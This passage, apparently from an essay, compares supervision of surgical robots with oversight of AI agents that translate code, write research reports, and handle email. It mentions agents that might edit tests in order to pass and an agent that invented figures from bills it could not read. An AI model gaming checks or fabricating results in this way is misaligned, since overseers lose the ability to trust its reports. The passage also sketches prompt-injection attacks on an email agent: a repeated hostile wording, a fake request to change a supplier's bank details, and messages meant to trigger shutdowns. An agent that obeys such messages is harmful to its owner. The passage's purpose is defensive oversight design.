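| Bounded workspace | Yes, in a sandbox | Yes, if the agent can only read and write its own files | Only if someone restricts sending |
| Supervisor could do it unaided | Usually, but slowly | Only with knowledge of the subject | Yes |
| One expert per agent | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
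| Stopping is safe | Yes, while the old program still runs | Yes | Usually, but sent messages stay sent |
| No deception | Mostly | Mostly, though web pages can mislead | No |

**Translating the codebase** comes closest to bone surgery. The accuracy findings carry over in a general form: a machine can reproduce a precisely specified target very consistently. So does the warning from knee surgery, where better alignment didn't lead to better knees. A translated program could pass every test and still be slow or hard to maintain. If a test treats an old bug as correct behaviour, the agent may reproduce the bug. The agent might also change the tests in order to pass, so the engineer should keep them where it can't edit them.

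One safety finding also gives engineers reason to expect to finish some of the translation themselves. In the three studies of active knee robots that reported abandoned cases, surgeons had to finish about 13% of the operations by other means. That percentage doesn't carry over to code. Engineers also don't need to stand by during the translation, because unfinished code can wait.

Only the supervision practices carry over to the research report. The accuracy findings don't apply because the report has no planned result to measure it against, and the harm from a misleading paragraph is very different from a surgical injury. The user can still approve the question, the kinds of source and the criteria for a good answer before the agent starts. She should also write down the limits that must still apply after later changes, because agents in one experiment kept to earlier constraints only about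 half the time. At the end, she can check the report against those limits and look up a sample of its references.

The surgical safety findings could be misleading for an agent that handles email. Suppose the agent handles 3,000 ordinary messages without leaking anything. If the messages were independent trials, this would put the leak rate below about 0.1%. But an attacker who finds one wording that works could send it 50 times and succeed every time.

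Supervision practices from medical robots carry over only partly to open-ended tasks, because an attacker can also target the supervisor. A request to update a regular supplier's bank details may look routine to both the supervisor and the agent. The supervisor would need separate evidence, such as a call to a phone number the company already had. An attacker could also exploit a rule that stops the agent after a suspicious message, by sending such messages to shut down the company's customer service. It might be better for the agent to set aside the suspicious message and continue with the others.

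### The practices that transfer best

Hard limits probably carry over best, because they work even when nobody is watching. An inbox agent that can draft replies but cannot send them to new addresses has fewer ways to leak data, however convincing a hostile message is. It also shouldn't be able to open password-reset emails, which could give it access to its owner's other accounts. The limits have to be outside the agent's control, as a knee robot's workspace should not depend on the robot's own estimate of where the knee is.

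Plan approval carries over to open-ended tasks when the plan is specific enough for the user to find a reason to reject it. If the plan is "Research the market and write a report", she has almost nothing to check. If it names the countries, the years and the main sources, she can notice that the agent has left out the country she cares about most.

Robots also depend on registration, the step that matches the plan to the patient's position. *Mid-to Long-Term Survival of Total Knee Arthroplasty in Hemophilic Arthropathy* describes patients whose joints were badly damaged by a bleeding disorder. Surgeons abandoned the robot in six operations because severe deformities had removed the points on the bone needed for registration, and in four more because the kneecap tendon got in the way during cutting. All ten patients had conventional surgery instead. Checking the match early let surgeons find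 the registration problem before the robot had cut anything.

An agent needs a similar check against reality. An engineer can run the tests on the old version of a program before the agent translates it, and confirm that customers use that version. Before the agent processes a folder of scanned bills, it can read out three amounts the user already knows. That test might have exposed the agent that couldn't read its bills and invented the figures.

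Checks need to continue throughout a task, not just at the start. Alghamdi and colleagues want verification to continue during the operation because the patient or a marker may move. In an office, a colleague may edit a file while the agent is using it. Where possible, the evidence for a check should also come from a different source than the one used to do the work. Alghamdi and colleagues warn that the type of scan used to plan an implant is also used to measure the result, so the same distortion can affect both. Similarly, when an agent checks its report against its own notes, the same error can be in both.

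Surgical teams also decide in advance when to stop. *The Application of Autonomous Dental Implant Robots in Avoiding Maxillary Sinus* lists unstable tracking, a system warning, excessive deviation and unexpected patient movement as reasons to interrupt drilling immediately. The team relied on the manufacturer's built-in monitoring and set no numerical limit of its own. An agent could similarly be set to stop when two sources contradict each other, when the same step fails for a third time, or when spending exceeds a set amount.

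The team must also know what to do next. *When seconds matter* recommends following fixed troubleshooting steps, switching promptly to another technique if a fault persists, and practising in simulations. A company could rehearse by stopping an agent halfway through a job on copied data, then timing how long its staff take to restore everything. Nagy and Haidegger suggest testing robots with deliberate surprises, such as a dropped object. For an agent, the surprise could be a missing file or an expired password.

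Even in surgery, aborted runs often go unreported. According to Alghamdi and colleagues, many studies of dental robots report the final accuracy but not how often the system lost track of the patient or the team had to repeat the registration. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* found 521 reports in an FDA database for 2017 to 2021, of which 71 mentioned a switch to manual technique and 146 a delay. These figures can't be converted into rates because the database doesn't show how many operations went smoothly.

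Leaving out aborted runs can make an agent look much better than it is. Suppose a company starts 100 jobs, stops 22 of them, and finds that 74 of the remaining 78 are correct. The agent's success rate is 95% if the company counts only finished jobs and 74% if it counts all 100. A useful report would also include the reason for each stop and whether the person or the agent noticed the problem.

### The findings that transfer worst

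Gains in accuracy don't carry over to open-ended tasks. An active robot was 0.2 mm more accurate than a passive one, but that result depended on particular machines, identical resin jaws and a plan to measure against. It is no reason to expect an agent to write a better report when its user intervenes less.

The assumption that a watching expert will see an error in time transfers just as badly, and the evidence for it is weak even in surgery. The studies of dental and knee robots didn't measure how many errors the surgeons caught. Nagy and Haidegger warn that a surgeon's awareness may decline while the robot works alone, making it harder to take over. An agent's supervisor is usually in a worse position, because the surgeon watches one slow tool in one place, while an agent can change several files in the time it takes to read a sentence. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6%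 of clearly dangerous commands, even though each command waited for their approval.

### Does open-ended work need more supervision?

The differences between surgery and open-ended work could justify supervising agents more closely than robots. If nobody can fully define an error in advance, no automatic test can catch every error, and a person has to use her judgement. One objection is that the same vagueness makes her judgement less reliable. She may approve a bad report because it reads well, or spoil a good one because it isn't what she expected.

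The break-even condition shows how both could be right. Suppose, using invented figures for a difficult, open-ended task, that an agent makes errors in 20% of its decisions, and its supervisor corrects 20% of those errors but wrongly changes 10% of the correct decisions. The error rate rises from 20% to 24%, so the agent's frequent mistakes don't by themselves make this supervisor useful. But if a missed error does ten times the harm of a wrong override, total harm falls by 16%. The case for more supervision is strongest where the agent's mistakes do the most harm, even if the supervisor is not very good at finding them.

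The reply also rests on the assumption that errors which are hard to define are hard to recognise, and there is evidence against this. The researchers who rejected agents' work on their unpublished questions caught problems that a test of whether the experiment worked would have missed. People overseeing a coding agent missed hidden defects in its programs, though such defects are usually easier to define than weaknesses in research. The samples are small and the tasks differ, but what the supervisor knows and examines may matter more than whether the error could have been defined beforehand.

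This favours changing how open-ended work is supervised, not simply supervising it more. The researchers judged finished work on questions they knew well, with time to think. Someone who watches every search an agent makes has less to judge and can interfere more often. An owner who wants a report on whether to open a shop in Leeds could approve the question and budget, let the agent work within fixed limits, and have someone who knows the local trade read the report before she signs a lease.
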